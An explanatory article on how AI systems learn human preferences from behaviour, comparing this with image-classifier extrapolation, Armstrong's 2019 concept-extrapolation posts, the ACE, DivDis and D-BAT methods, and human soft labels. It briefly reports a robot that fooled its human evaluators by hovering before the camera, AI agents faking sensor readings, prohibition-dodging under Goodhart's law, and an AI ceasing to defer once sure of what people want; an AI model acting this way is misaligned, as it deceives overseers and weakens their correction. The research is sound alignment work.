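# Learning human preferences from behaviour when the preferences themselves are unclear

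## Learning what people want from what they do

Preference learning is the part of artificial intelligence concerned with inferring people's preferences from what they do, say and choose. Engineers use it when a goal is too complicated to write down. A chess program needs only the rules for winning, but nobody has comparable rules for running a household well, so a household robot has to learn them by observing the household. It sees only a small sample of the situations it will meet and has to generalise from these to the rest.

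Suppose a robot has watched a family for a month. Every evening before dinner, somebody puts the toys from the living-room floor into a chest. Then one evening the younger child builds a castle of wooden blocks across half the floor and falls asleep before finishing it. The robot has often seen blocks put away, but it has never seen a half-built castle. It could put the castle away, leave it, or ask. If it asks, the parents may have a firm view that it never had the chance to observe. Or they may find that they have no view: one wants the floor back, the other hates to spoil the game, and tomorrow they might well swap sides. More observation would help the robot learn a view the parents already have, but it is much less clear what would help if they don't have one.

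Researchers already build systems that learn this way, but the systems have trouble with unfamiliar situations. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, tested several in simulated homes, where a robot had to predict from past routines which objects the resident would move next, and move them first. An earlier method named STREAK scored 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1 when tested against a fixed recording of the routine. Once the simulated resident could react to the robot, the score fell to 0.002, and the resident made about 2.6 times as many moves as with no robot. Each wrong move left the house in a state unlike those in the recordings, which made the next prediction worse. Patel and Chernova's own method saved the resident about 18 percent of the moves. A language model played the resident, so the numbers may not carry over to real families, but a robot's mistakes can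 still create situations it hasn't seen before.

Asking is the natural remedy, and it works well for some gaps. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the example of a robot that serves coffee in the wrong mug because nothing in a mug's appearance shows whose it is. The system uses smart glasses to share the user's view and asks about an object while the user is handling it. This helps when the person knows the answer, as a mug's owner does, but the parents in front of the castle may not have one.

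### The basic terms

A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome or option over another. Preferences can change from day to day, and they need not cover every pair of options. The parents prefer a clear floor at dinner to a cluttered one, but they may have no ranking of "castle left standing" against "castle put away".

A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for what the person wants more. A clear floor might get 10 and a cluttered one 4. In machine learning it is usually called a reward function, and the numbers often attach to a situation together with an action taken in it. Because every outcome has a number, any two outcomes are either ranked or exactly tied, even if the person had no opinion about them. Somebody or something has therefore filled the gaps in the person's preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in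 AI Alignment*, dispute that preferences are the right starting point for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. They write that what they regard as the dominant practice assumes that preferences represent human values adequately and that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible.

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring the reward function that a person's observed behaviour appears to pursue. Ordinary reinforcement learning begins with a reward function and finds, by trial and error, behaviour that collects a lot of reward. The inverse problem begins with the behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces the idea to a 1998 paper by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and to a paper that Russell wrote with Andrew Ng in 2000. In the usual set-up, the data are recorded sequences of situations and actions,

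s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …

and the program searches for the parameters θ of a reward function r_θ(s, a) that best account for them. In outline, it proposes a reward function, works out what behaviour would do best under that function, compares the result with the record, and adjusts θ. From the family's month of evenings it might arrive at a high reward for a floor with no toys on it.

A robot could instead copy what it has seen people do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes Ng and Russell's reason for inferring a reward function, which is that it often describes behaviour far more concisely than a list of actions. A reward function also applies to situations that were not observed. Engineers have inferred reward functions from expert driving and used them to steer self-driving vehicles in environments that the demonstrations did not include.

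More than one reward function can fit the same behaviour, which is why the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the problem as inherently ill-posed. For example, "keep the floor clear" and "put away whatever nobody is still using" lead to the same actions on every evening the robot has seen, but to different actions with the castle.

A reward model is a trained network that predicts which of several outputs people would prefer and scores them accordingly. Chatbot developers, for example, show people two answers to the same question, record which one each person picks, and train a network to predict the picks. The network can then score answers that no person has read. The same kind of evidence works outside language. *PARAssist* (2026) mentions an earlier system that learned a user's preferred driving style from choices between pairs of trajectories.

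The remaining vocabulary comes from image recognition. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. To build one that recognises dogs, engineers collect photographs, label each "dog" or "not dog", and adjust a network until its answers match the labels. Each labelled photograph is a training example. The finished network gives an answer for any photograph, so it draws a boundary between what counts as a dog and what does not. Extrapolation is applying the category to cases unlike the examples, such as a breed missing from the training photographs or a dog in a Halloween costume.

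In *TidyBot*, Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) gave a language model four examples of where one person keeps clothes: a yellow shirt and white socks in the drawer, and a dark purple shirt and a black shirt in the closet. The model summarised these as a rule, light clothes in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet, and applied it to new garments, assigning navy socks to the closet and a beige shirt to the drawer. On a benchmark of 96 sorting tasks, the method put 91.2 percent of new objects where the person wanted them, and a physical robot achieved 85.0 percent in real-world tests.

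That is successful extrapolation from very little. But the benchmark gives each object one correct place, so a high score is no evidence about objects that the owner has no settled place for. A shirt with broad black and white stripes might be one. It is a borderline case if competent judges who know all the relevant facts still do not clearly put it on either side of the boundary.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once it is strongly optimised. A robot rewarded for the number of toys missing from the floor may sweep them all under the sofa. Learned measures have the same weakness. In a 2017 experiment described by DeepMind, researchers trained a reward model on people's judgements of a simulated robot's attempts to grasp an object. The robot learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that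 it looked to the human evaluator as if it had succeeded.

### The exchange of 2019

The comparison between preferences and pictures came from work on Goodhart's law. *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019), a LessWrong post, discusses a known problem with prohibitions. If people tell an AI to avoid a particular bad action, it may do almost exactly what it would have done anyway, changing only enough to avoid the action they named. The same can happen each time they add another prohibition.

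Armstrong thought that this differed in one respect from the textbook version of Goodhart's law. A company's owners and managers both know roughly what a successful company is, but they use the share price because success is hard to measure. With an AI, the goal itself is hard to define. But people can include in the AI's goal their own doubts about how they have stated it, an option the company's owners lack.

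The proposal was to treat an instruction as information about what people want. "Avoid X" becomes "I am telling you to avoid X", one example from a larger class of things to avoid. (Armstrong's illustration was a robot on a grid which, after learning not to run over a baby, ran over vases.) In symbols, let U be what people actually want and W their best attempt to specify it. The AI's goal is then

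V = W + Δ,

where Δ encodes the fact that W is only an imperfect example of U. Here Armstrong brought in the classifier. A network could in principle treat "dog" as meaning anything nearly identical to its training photographs, and everything else as "cat". That would be a terrible design, and modern networks avoid it by treating the photographs as instances of a broader and vaguer concept. Armstrong asked whether a network could get from people's attempts to define friendliness to a decent estimate of friendliness in the same way.

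The post ended with a rough procedure in which people give the AI W and encode the doubts they know they have about W. The AI then judges from their later behaviour how well they encoded those doubts, and corrects accordingly. In the comments, Armstrong called this part aspirational and underdeveloped.

Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the forum, asked what kind of mathematical object the encoded doubt was, and how the AI would discover a doubt that people had left out. Dai also pointed to an essay by Jessica Taylor on corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down. Taylor had considered several ways for an AI to represent people's uncertainty about their own utility functions and concluded that none would produce corrigibility. As Armstrong later restated the worry, an AI that holds back because it has not yet established what people want has no reason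 to hold back once it has.

Armstrong answered that this doubt would not go away. The proposal did not assume that people know their utility functions, or that an AI watching them for long enough would converge on a single one. The AI would draw boundaries "that humans don't know and can't know", as image-recognition networks do. Armstrong wrote that "fuzziness" was perhaps a better word than "uncertainty", because complete knowledge of the universe, logic and human brains would not remove it. Dai then asked whether an AI with a permanently fuzzy goal would waste enormous resources on things that people might have valued but do not. Armstrong accepted that there would be some loss but thought it could be worth it.

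In a second post, *Uncertainty versus fuzziness versus extrapolation desiderata* (2019), Armstrong distinguished three things that the first had conflated: ignorance about the world (uncertainty), the lack of a settled answer in the preferences themselves (fuzziness), and the properties people want from whatever method extends their examples to new cases (extrapolation desiderata). He also revised his advice from the first post, published in April, that the important thing was to model one's uncertainty and overconfidence correctly. He now said it was to model one's fuzziness and extrapolation desiderata.

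In early June the alignment researcher Abram Demski replied to the April post with *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), which questions whether a mixture of imperfect goals is any safer to optimise than a single imperfect goal. On 17 June Armstrong published a research agenda for assembling a person's preferences into one utility function. It starts from partial preferences, which are preferences between two situations that differ in one respect, held within a person's own mental model. For example, someone who would rather go to the cinema with a friend thinks about the film, the friend and almost nothing else when forming that preference. By 2022 Armstrong was working on the general problem under the name concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the AI alignment research podcast AXRP, introduces it with the example of a classifier that has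 learned to recognise hot dogs and is then shown a new combination of sausage and bread.

### Two claims

The exchange contains two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that learning preferences poses the same extrapolation problem as classifying images. In both cases a system gets a limited set of judged examples and has to draw a boundary that covers everything else, but the examples alone do not determine where the boundary goes. If the two problems are similar enough, what researchers have learned about classifiers, including how they fail, should also apply to systems that learn preferences. An obvious objection is that the correct label for a photograph usually depends on a fact, such as which species of animal stood in front of the camera, and it is not clear whether there is a comparable fact about the castle on the living-room floor.

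The other claim is that a system must model unclear human judgements rather than replace them with a fixed answer. If the parents were asked about the castle on ten evenings and answered "leave it" on six and "clear it" on four, a designer could round this to "leave it" or build a system that keeps the split and takes it into account when acting. Armstrong gave reasons for the second option in an interview that September, the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). Armstrong said that human values are contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and that only the last of these is really hard to deal with. The example was an elected leader who begins to govern in an authoritarian way. People have a category for tyranny, which they should resist, and another for ordinary democratic politics, which they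 should put up with until the next election. The new case has features of both. On Armstrong's account, people who have never considered such a case don't yet have a preference about it for an observer to discover.

Economists face a similar problem. Johanna Thoma, a philosopher at the University of Bayreuth, argued in 2026 that the standard theory of choice models people's attitudes as precise when they are often fuzzy. Some economists defend the precision by arguing that people ought to have precise preferences. Thoma replies that even if they ought to, this doesn't mean their true welfare can be measured precisely now.

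The two claims are independent. Someone could agree that preferences extend to new cases much as the word "dog" does, and still want the robot to round a six-to-four split to "leave it", since most image classifiers learn from a single label per picture. Someone could also find the comparison with images misleading and still object to the rounding.

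## How an image classifier extends a category beyond its examples

Armstrong's comparison relies on image classifiers being able to extend a category beyond their examples. Whether they do this well depends on what the category's boundary is supposed to match, which is surprisingly hard to state even for an ordinary category like "dog".

The training photographs alone can't define the category. A network that accepted only near-copies of them, the design Armstrong dismissed in the April post, would score perfectly on its training set but fail on photographs of new dogs. Engineers call this overfitting, and they check for it by holding back some labelled photographs during training and then testing the network on them.

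Perhaps an image shows a dog if a person who looked at it would say so. Nobody could collect all those opinions, because there are too many possible images. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, which allows about 10^7398 different images, though nearly all of them look like static. The opinions themselves are also a problem, as Armstrong's second post of 2019 illustrated with two examples.

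One example was a photograph that apparently shows a cat. Armstrong's colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre in Oxford, consistently misidentified it when he tried it on them. A sufficiently capable system might pick up cat-like features that people overlook and correctly answer "not a dog". The other example was an imaginary photograph of a close friend holding a sign that begs the viewer to label the image "dog" so that kidnappers will let the friend go. Most people would choose "dog" at once.

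Armstrong's colleagues tried to name the animal and got it wrong, and they would presumably change their answer if they saw the same cat from another angle. The person looking at the kidnapped friend recognises what is in the picture and gives a false label on purpose. A classifier that reproduced human labels everywhere would copy both the error and the coerced answer. To match what people mean by "dog", its labels must sometimes differ from the ones people give.

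When a classifier disagrees with people, that alone doesn't justify overruling them, because the classifier could just as easily be wrong. Deciding which is wrong takes evidence other than the classifier's own output. For the cat photograph, this evidence is easy to get, because the photograph shows a real animal whose owner knows what it was.

### Huskies and snow

Testing on held-back photographs exposes a network that has memorised its examples, but not one that has learned the wrong category if the wrong and right categories coincide in every available photograph. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained such a classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture and "husky"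 otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

The researchers then showed people ten of the classifier's predictions, including misclassified pictures of a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. More than a third said they trusted the classifier, and slightly fewer than half mentioned snow as something it might be using. Trust dropped substantially once they saw which parts of the pictures had driven the predictions. The sample was small, but many people missed the cause despite seeing both mistakes.

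It is natural to say that this classifier was wrong about wolves. But going by the 20 photographs alone, the label "wolf" could just as well have meant "animal on snow". Both rules fit every example. This is called underspecification: several rules describe the data equally well, and the data give no reason to prefer one of them. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, define the set of surviving rules. If F contains all the rules a network could learn, and L_p(f) is the average loss of rule f on data from a source p, then

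F^ε = { f ∈ F : L_p(f) ≤ ε }

contains every rule that does almost perfectly on that source, where ε is a small number. The wolf rule and the snow rule both belong to it. Since any two rules in the set give nearly the same answers on data from p, collecting more photographs from the same source will not separate them, however many there are.

Training tends to settle on the simplest feature that works, and snow is large, white and easy to detect. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier experiments which found that a network may rely on the simplest feature alone even when a more complex one predicts the labels better. Engineers cannot just remove the bias towards simple features, because it is also one explanation for why networks generalise as well as they do.

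The same thing can happen unintentionally. Lee and colleagues cite an examination of a chest X-ray collection in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin chest drain to treat it. A classifier trained on these images can learn to detect the drain. It then does worse on untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

If the husky experiment had included a few photographs of wolves on grass, engineers could have given them extra weight in training. Most research on the problem assumes that some exceptions like these exist. Reweighting can't help when the correlation is complete, because there are no exceptions to give extra weight.

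### Training classifiers to disagree

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, take up the case of complete correlation and give a formal definition of concept extrapolation, the problem Armstrong had been working on since the 2019 posts. Let C be a human concept, understood as a function that gives every input x a label C(x). Inputs come from two places. The source p_S supplies inputs with labels, and on these the labels match the concept perfectly. The target p_T supplies inputs without labels. Concept extrapolation is the problem of producing a classifier p_θ(y|x) that reproduces C on the target, using only the labelled inputs from the source and the unlabelled ones from the target. A good solution has a low value of

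ε_T(θ) = E over x from p_T of [ C(x) ≠ argmax_y p_θ(y|x) ],

which is the share of target inputs for which the classifier's most probable answer differs from the concept's. Nobody can calculate this share from the data supplied, because the target labels are missing.

Several human concepts, C₁ to C_F, may also agree on every source input and differ only on the target. No method can then determine from the data which one was intended. Daniels and colleagues therefore have a more modest aim, which they call diverse generalisation. They train one classifier for each candidate concept and leave the choice between them until somebody can supply more information. In the husky example, one classifier would sort by animal and another by background.

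Their method is ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. With two classifiers, A and B, it works like this:

1. A and B both train on the labelled photographs in the usual way, so that both get these right.
2. Both process the unlabelled photographs. For each photograph, the program multiplies the probability that A gives to "wolf" by the probability that B gives to "husky". It also does the reverse, with "husky" from A and "wolf" from B. A high product means that the two already lean in different directions.
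3. For each of these two patterns, the program selects the photographs with the highest products. How many it selects depends on a figure set by the engineers, the lowest rate at which they think the two concepts disagree in the new photographs. With a figure of 10 percent and 100 photographs, it selects five for each pattern.
4. The program treats the disagreements on the selected photographs as if they were correct labels and trains A and B towards them. The remaining unlabelled photographs have no influence.
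5. It repeats the selection with every new batch of photographs, raising the assumed rate gradually from zero to the full figure.

Afterwards, a person labels a few photographs that A and B classify differently, and the engineers keep the classifier that gets them right. Alternatively, they can keep both and treat a disagreement as a warning.

Suppose classifier A gives a husky on snow a 0.6 probability of being a wolf, and classifier B gives it 0.3. Multiplying A's probability for "wolf" by B's probability for "husky" gives 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. For an ordinary wolf on snow, which both classifiers give 0.95, the product is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. The program therefore selects the husky, not the wolf. Training pushes A's 0.6 towards 1 and B's 0.3 towards 0. If this goes well, a slight difference between two similar classifiers grows until one detects snow and the other detects wolves.

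Training for confident answers also pushes each boundary away from the selected photographs, into regions with few photographs of any kind. Daniels and colleagues assume that the boundaries of human concepts lie in such gaps too. This seems reasonable for wolves and huskies, but less so for categories that shade into each other, because borderline cases may fill the gap.

Two methods from 2022 had used disagreement in other ways. DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, trains its classifiers until their answers on the unlabelled images are close to statistically independent, so that knowing one answer does not help to predict the other. It does this by minimising their mutual information,

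D_KL( p(a, b) ‖ p(a) p(b) ),

a measure of how far the joint distribution of the answers a and b is from what independence would give. It is zero when they are independent. Why not simply reward opposite answers? Because a classifier and its exact opposite disagree about every image while using the same feature.

D-BAT, the method of Pagliardini and colleagues, does reward disagreement everywhere. Engineers train one model normally and then train another that has to fit the same labelled data, with a penalty for agreeing with the first model on the unlabelled images. For each of these images the penalty is

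−log( p_A(0) · p_B(1) + p_A(1) · p_B(0) ),

where p_A(0) is the probability that model A gives to category 0, and so on. The penalty vanishes only if the two models are certain to differ. The exact-opposite trick fails here because the second model still has to get the labelled data right.

Each method assumes something about how often the two concepts give different labels to a new image, which Daniels and colleagues call the mix rate. DivDis suits a mix rate of 0.5, because two independent concepts that each split the images evenly differ on half of them. D-BAT suits a mix rate of 1, at which every new photograph shows a husky on snow or a wolf without snow. ACE requires only that the true mix rate be at least as high as the engineers' figure. Daniels and colleagues prove that, under these conditions and with complete correlation, the correct pair of classifiers achieves the lowest possible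 loss.

The researchers compared the methods on six sets of images and texts at mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. One set, Waterbirds, shows land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water. In another, made from photographs of celebrities, the training data contain only blond women and dark-haired men. ACE with an assumed mix rate of 0.1 beat the other methods when the true rate was 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the true rate rose. With an assumed rate of 0.5, it was the best method at true rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly below that. DivDis did best at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1. Each method therefore did well roughly where its assumption held. The researchers used the true test labels to decide which classifier stood for which concept, so the scores measure whether the pair included the right classifier, and identifying it would take a further step.

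Choosing between the classifiers can take few labels. Lee and colleagues usually used 16, chosen from the images on which the classifiers differed most. In one experiment, where each image combined a handwritten digit with a picture of a car or a truck, a single label was enough. They could also choose without new labels by checking which part of a training image each classifier relied on, since a person who knows that the vehicle matters can reject the classifier that relies on the digit. How the pair was trained mattered much more. On a version of Waterbirds with complete correlation between bird and background, DivDis reached 82.4 percent accuracy on the worst combination of the two. Two ordinary networks trained separately reached 34.8 percent, and choosing between them with extra labels raised this only to 36.0 because neither had learned to rely on the bird.

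Daniels and colleagues also ran the methods on the standard version of Waterbirds, in which some training photographs break the usual pairing of bird and background. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and the last column gives the accuracy in classifying birds for the combination of bird and background with the lowest score.

| Method | Bird | Background | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
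| ACE, assumed rate 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE, assumed rate 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |

ACE leads DivDis by about three points in the last column, but the DivDis figure has an uncertainty of about eight, so the lead is weak evidence that ACE is better. The background column is more informative. It shows that with the higher assumed rate, one of ACE's classifiers learned to recognise backgrounds, although it was given labels only for birds. With the lower rate, ACE hardly improved on ordinary training where it mattered most.

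Another test used sensors that an AI agent might tamper with. In the trusted data the readings are always accurate, so they look good exactly when the outcome is good. In the untrusted data about 10 percent of the good readings are fake. The best existing method outperformed ACE on both benchmarks, but ACE came within one percentage point of it on one and beat the simple baselines on the other. The best method looks for contradictions between sensors. ACE did not use these contradictions, so it might still work against an agent whose fake readings agree with each other.

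### What the examples leave open

ACE's weak point is the assumed rate. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying a range of rates and keeping the highest one that doesn't noticeably raise the loss on held-out data. This gave a very strong signal on artificial image sets and a moderate one on realistic sets, but they chose the threshold knowing the right answer and call it somewhat ad hoc. They also point out that disagreement alone is not always enough. Two classifiers can both get the old images right but differ over some unrelated feature of the new ones, in which case neither may match anything a person had in mind.

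Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had already independently tested DivDis and D-BAT in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. ("OOD" stands for out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data.) Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled images moved away from the mix that suited the method. Using the second-best combination of network design and prior training instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Training more than two classifiers, to raise the chance that one would be right, brought no meaningful improvement.

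The most striking result came from keeping the labelled images fixed while changing the unlabelled ones. With one set of unlabelled images, a simple network found the intended category and a more elaborate one did no better than guessing. With another set, the results were reversed. Because the labels were the same each time, they cannot have determined how the category extended. That depended on the network's design and the unlabelled images, both of which engineers choose.

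For some years there was reason to think that underspecification was rare in practice, and so less of a problem. On many benchmarks, the models that do best on familiar images also do best on unfamiliar ones, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". If models often relied on features like snow, we would expect some that score high on familiar images to do badly on unfamiliar ones.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found that the pattern is often an effect of averaging (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, NeurIPS, 2025). For each benchmark, they trained hundreds or thousands of models, up to 4,200, and recorded which unfamiliar images each model got right. They then searched for a subset of those images on which the models that were more accurate on familiar data tended to be *less* accurate.

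In a benchmark of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, the correlation was 0.89 across the whole unfamiliar set but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 images, about 16 percent of the total. The subset showed bobcats half hidden or photographed in infrared, while the remaining images looked like the training photographs, with bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 overall and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, more than three quarters of the total. A developer who picked the model with the best overall score would have ended up with one that tended to do worse on most of the X-rays.

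Anyone who searches 70,000 images for a surprising subset is likely to find one, so the researchers tested each subset on models that had played no part in the search. The negative correlation held, even when the new models used different designs. Random subsets kept the usual positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero, so general difficulty does not explain the result. The subsets varied widely in size, and one benchmark of objects in different artistic styles yielded only 250 images out of 3,929. Models trained to connect images with text generally showed positive correlations even on the selected subsets, but Salaudeen and colleagues warn against calling these models robust, since their training data may have included the same images.

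### Images on which people differ

In all these benchmarks, every image has one right answer. The definition of concept extrapolation also requires this, because C gives each input a label. The definition therefore does not cover images that people do not clearly place on one side of the boundary. Such images are fairly common in uncurated collections, and the usual practice is to record the most popular answer and discard the rest.

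*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR10H, a dataset that gives each image a soft label, which records how people's judgements were spread over the possible answers instead of only the most common one. The images are the 10,000 test images of CIFAR10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories that include dog, cat, deer, horse and truck. The researchers recruited 2,571 online workers, who each sorted 200 images by clicking on one of the ten labels. After the researchers discarded the work of 14 people who failed checks on obvious pictures, 511,400 judgements remained, or about 51 per image, with a range from 47 to 63.

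To see what the most common answer leaves out, imagine a blurry image that 30 people call a cat and 21 call a dog. Its soft label is 0.59 for cat and 0.41 for dog. The usual procedure gives it the label "cat", the same as a picture that all 51 people called a cat. This changes what a network learns, because training minimises a loss. The usual one is the cross-entropy, which for a single image is

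−Σ_c p_hum(c|x) · log p_θ(c|x),

where p_hum(c|x) is the share of people who chose category c and p_θ(c|x) is the probability that the network gives to it. With the single label "cat", the human share becomes 1 for cat and 0 for dog. A network that is 99 percent sure of "cat" then has a loss of only 0.01, and one that matches the people, with 59 percent for cat and 41 for dog, has a loss of 0.53. With the soft label, the overconfident network's loss is 1.90 and the matching network's is 0.68. Training on the single label therefore pushes the network to be certain about an image that divided the people who looked at it. As Peterson and colleagues put it in more formal terms, the most common label is the best choice only if every other category has a probability of zero.

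The researchers trained eight kinds of network on the soft labels and the same eight on ordinary single labels, then tested them all on images increasingly unlike the training set.

| Test images | Accuracy, single labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Reduction in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 29% |
| ImageNet-Far (most distant) | 49.4% | 51.4% | 38% |

Accuracy rose by one or two points, while cross-entropy fell much more, from 0.7 to 0.5 on CIFAR10 and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the most distant set. The researchers calculated cross-entropy against ordinary single labels, so the networks did not gain simply from being tested on the kind of label they had trained on. The improvement came largely because networks trained on soft labels were much less confident in their mistakes and only slightly less confident in their correct answers. Their second guesses also improved,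 by about 5 percent on average. Peterson and colleagues compared human soft labels with artificial ways of spreading probability over several categories, and concluded that the benefit came specifically from matching human uncertainty.

For the most distant test set, the researchers chose animals and objects only loosely related to the original ten categories. They counted ibexes and gazelles as deer, and zebras as horses. But an ibex is a wild goat and a gazelle is an antelope, so a network that didn't classify an ibex as a deer would have been zoologically correct but marked wrong. The 51.4 percent figure therefore partly measures agreement with the researchers' decision about how broadly to define "deer", which the training photographs hadn't settled.

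It is also unclear where the extra accuracy comes from. Asking 50 people about an image yields a soft label, but their majority answer can also correct a mistaken original label. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (May 2026) warns that reported gains in accuracy may simply reflect such corrections, which is a serious possibility when the gains are one or two points. The paper also found that networks trained on human soft labels matched human uncertainty throughout training, more closely than networks trained on single labels and notably more closely than those trained on soft labels generated by another model. The case for soft labels therefore looks stronger for matching human uncertainty than for improving accuracy.

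Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared networks trained on soft labels, which record the spread of human answers, with networks trained on single labels. They used CIFAR10H and two sets of texts, one about whether a sentence follows from another and one that included judgements of politeness. On all three, the networks trained on soft labels were at least as accurate. The distance between their answers and the spread of human answers was 32 percent smaller on average, and their uncertainty about individual items tracked human uncertainty much better. Singh and colleagues conclude that when people legitimately disagree, the spread of their answers is the correct thing to learn and should not be treated as a noisy estimate of one true answer.

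Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR10 partly because its images are so small that people label them differently. Sharper photographs would settle many of these disagreements, because the blurry animal was in fact a cat or a dog. For those images, the spread of answers measures how hard the picture is to see. But people can disagree about whether an email is polite even when they can read it clearly. This makes judgements of politeness more like preferences, for which soft labels raise problems of their own.

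*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind study in which people and models looked at three images and picked the odd one out. Unlike a label such as "cat", this choice can't be checked against the actual animal. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, while most vision models pick the cat because of superficial features such as background colour and texture. Such a model may sort dog breeds very well but lack the broader categories that people use when they meet something new.

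Millions of human answers to such questions already existed, but they covered only a few thousand images, and large models trained directly on them overfitted. The researchers instead used the answers to adjust a single strong model so that it imitated people's choices and their uncertainty. This "teacher" reached 61.7 percent agreement with human answers. The practical maximum was about 66.7 percent because people disagreed with one another. The teacher then produced soft labels for a much larger set of image triplets, and other models trained on those labels. Soft labels from a model can carry that model's biases, as the 2026 assessment points out, but this teacher had at least learned from human judgements first.

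The retrained models agreed with people much more often and became better at ordinary classification. When they had to learn a category from one labelled example, they improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. On a set of photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. One original model had represented lizards as similar to plants and fruit of the same colour and texture. After retraining, it represented them as closer to other animals, which helps if the single example of "animal" is a lizard. The models' uncertainty also became more human. On triplets from broadly different categories, its correlation with how long people took to answer rose from almost zero to about 0.5.

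The researchers put human agreement at 89 percent when the task was to recognise the edge of a familiar category, and at 62 percent for triplets from broadly different categories, where random choice would give 33 percent. The retrained models scored between 66 and 69 percent on the second kind of triplet. They could exceed the human figure because the test compared them with the majority answer for each triplet, and individual people often depart from the majority. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) shows a triplet of some lemons, a red telephone booth and a gazelle. People disagreed about which one doesn't belong, even though all three are easy to recognise.

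## Why behaviour alone does not determine preferences

The image experiments all started from labels that people had provided, such as "cat". A system that learns preferences from behaviour has no such labels. It records a parent putting toys into a chest, but nobody has labelled the action "wants a clear floor".

What people do depends on what they want and how they decide. They overlook options, misjudge risks, follow habits and give in to cravings. An observer sees only the resulting action and has to infer what the person wants from it. This requires assumptions about how the person decides, even if they decide well, because people who decide well look ahead. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point for games that last several rounds, where the same move can have different values under different assumptions about planning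 or about the other player, even if the preferences stay fixed.

### A smoker who wants to quit

Inverse reinforcement learning usually allows for imperfect decisions by treating them as noise. In the standard noisy-choice model, also known as Boltzmann rationality, the probability that a person chooses option a is

P(a) = exp(βR(a)) / Σ_b exp(βR(b)),

where R(a) is the reward of option a and the sum runs over all the options. The number β describes how reliably the person picks the better ones. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the best. If an action has later consequences, R(a) gives way to the total reward the person can expect after it, provided they act as well as possible from then on.

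Suppose that someone who says they want to quit smoking lights up on 7 out of 10 occasions. Dividing the probability of smoking by the probability of refraining cancels the sum and leaves

exp(β · [R(smoke) − R(refrain)]) = 7/3,

so β times the difference in reward is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The record fixes this product and nothing else.

| β | R(smoke) − R(refrain) | What this would mean |
|---|---|---|
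| 1 | 0.85 | The person somewhat prefers smoking and chooses with some noise |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | The person strongly prefers smoking but chooses much more erratically |
| −1 | −0.85 | The person prefers not to smoke and tends to pick the worse option |

All three rows predict 7 cigarettes on 10 occasions. Another thousand observations would make the estimate of 0.85 more precise, but they wouldn't help to split it into its two factors.

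In the first two rows, the person prefers smoking. If β is the same in all of this person's choices, every difference in reward is ten times as large in one row as in the other, but the person's rankings and trade-offs are the same. The size of the differences matters when an AI has to weigh the smoker's pleasure against the discomfort of another person in the room. The last row reverses the ranking. It is the only one that matches what the person says, but the standard model excludes it by requiring β to be positive. An AI that relied on the model would conclude that the person prefers smoking and might buy them more cigarettes.

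Nobody has a β of −1 in everything they do. An engineer could estimate β from choices where the right answer is obvious, such as taking a hand off a hot stove, and then use that value for cigarettes. This requires two assumptions that do not come from the record of behaviour: that the engineer knows what people want at a hot stove, and that people decide about cigarettes as well as they decide about stoves.

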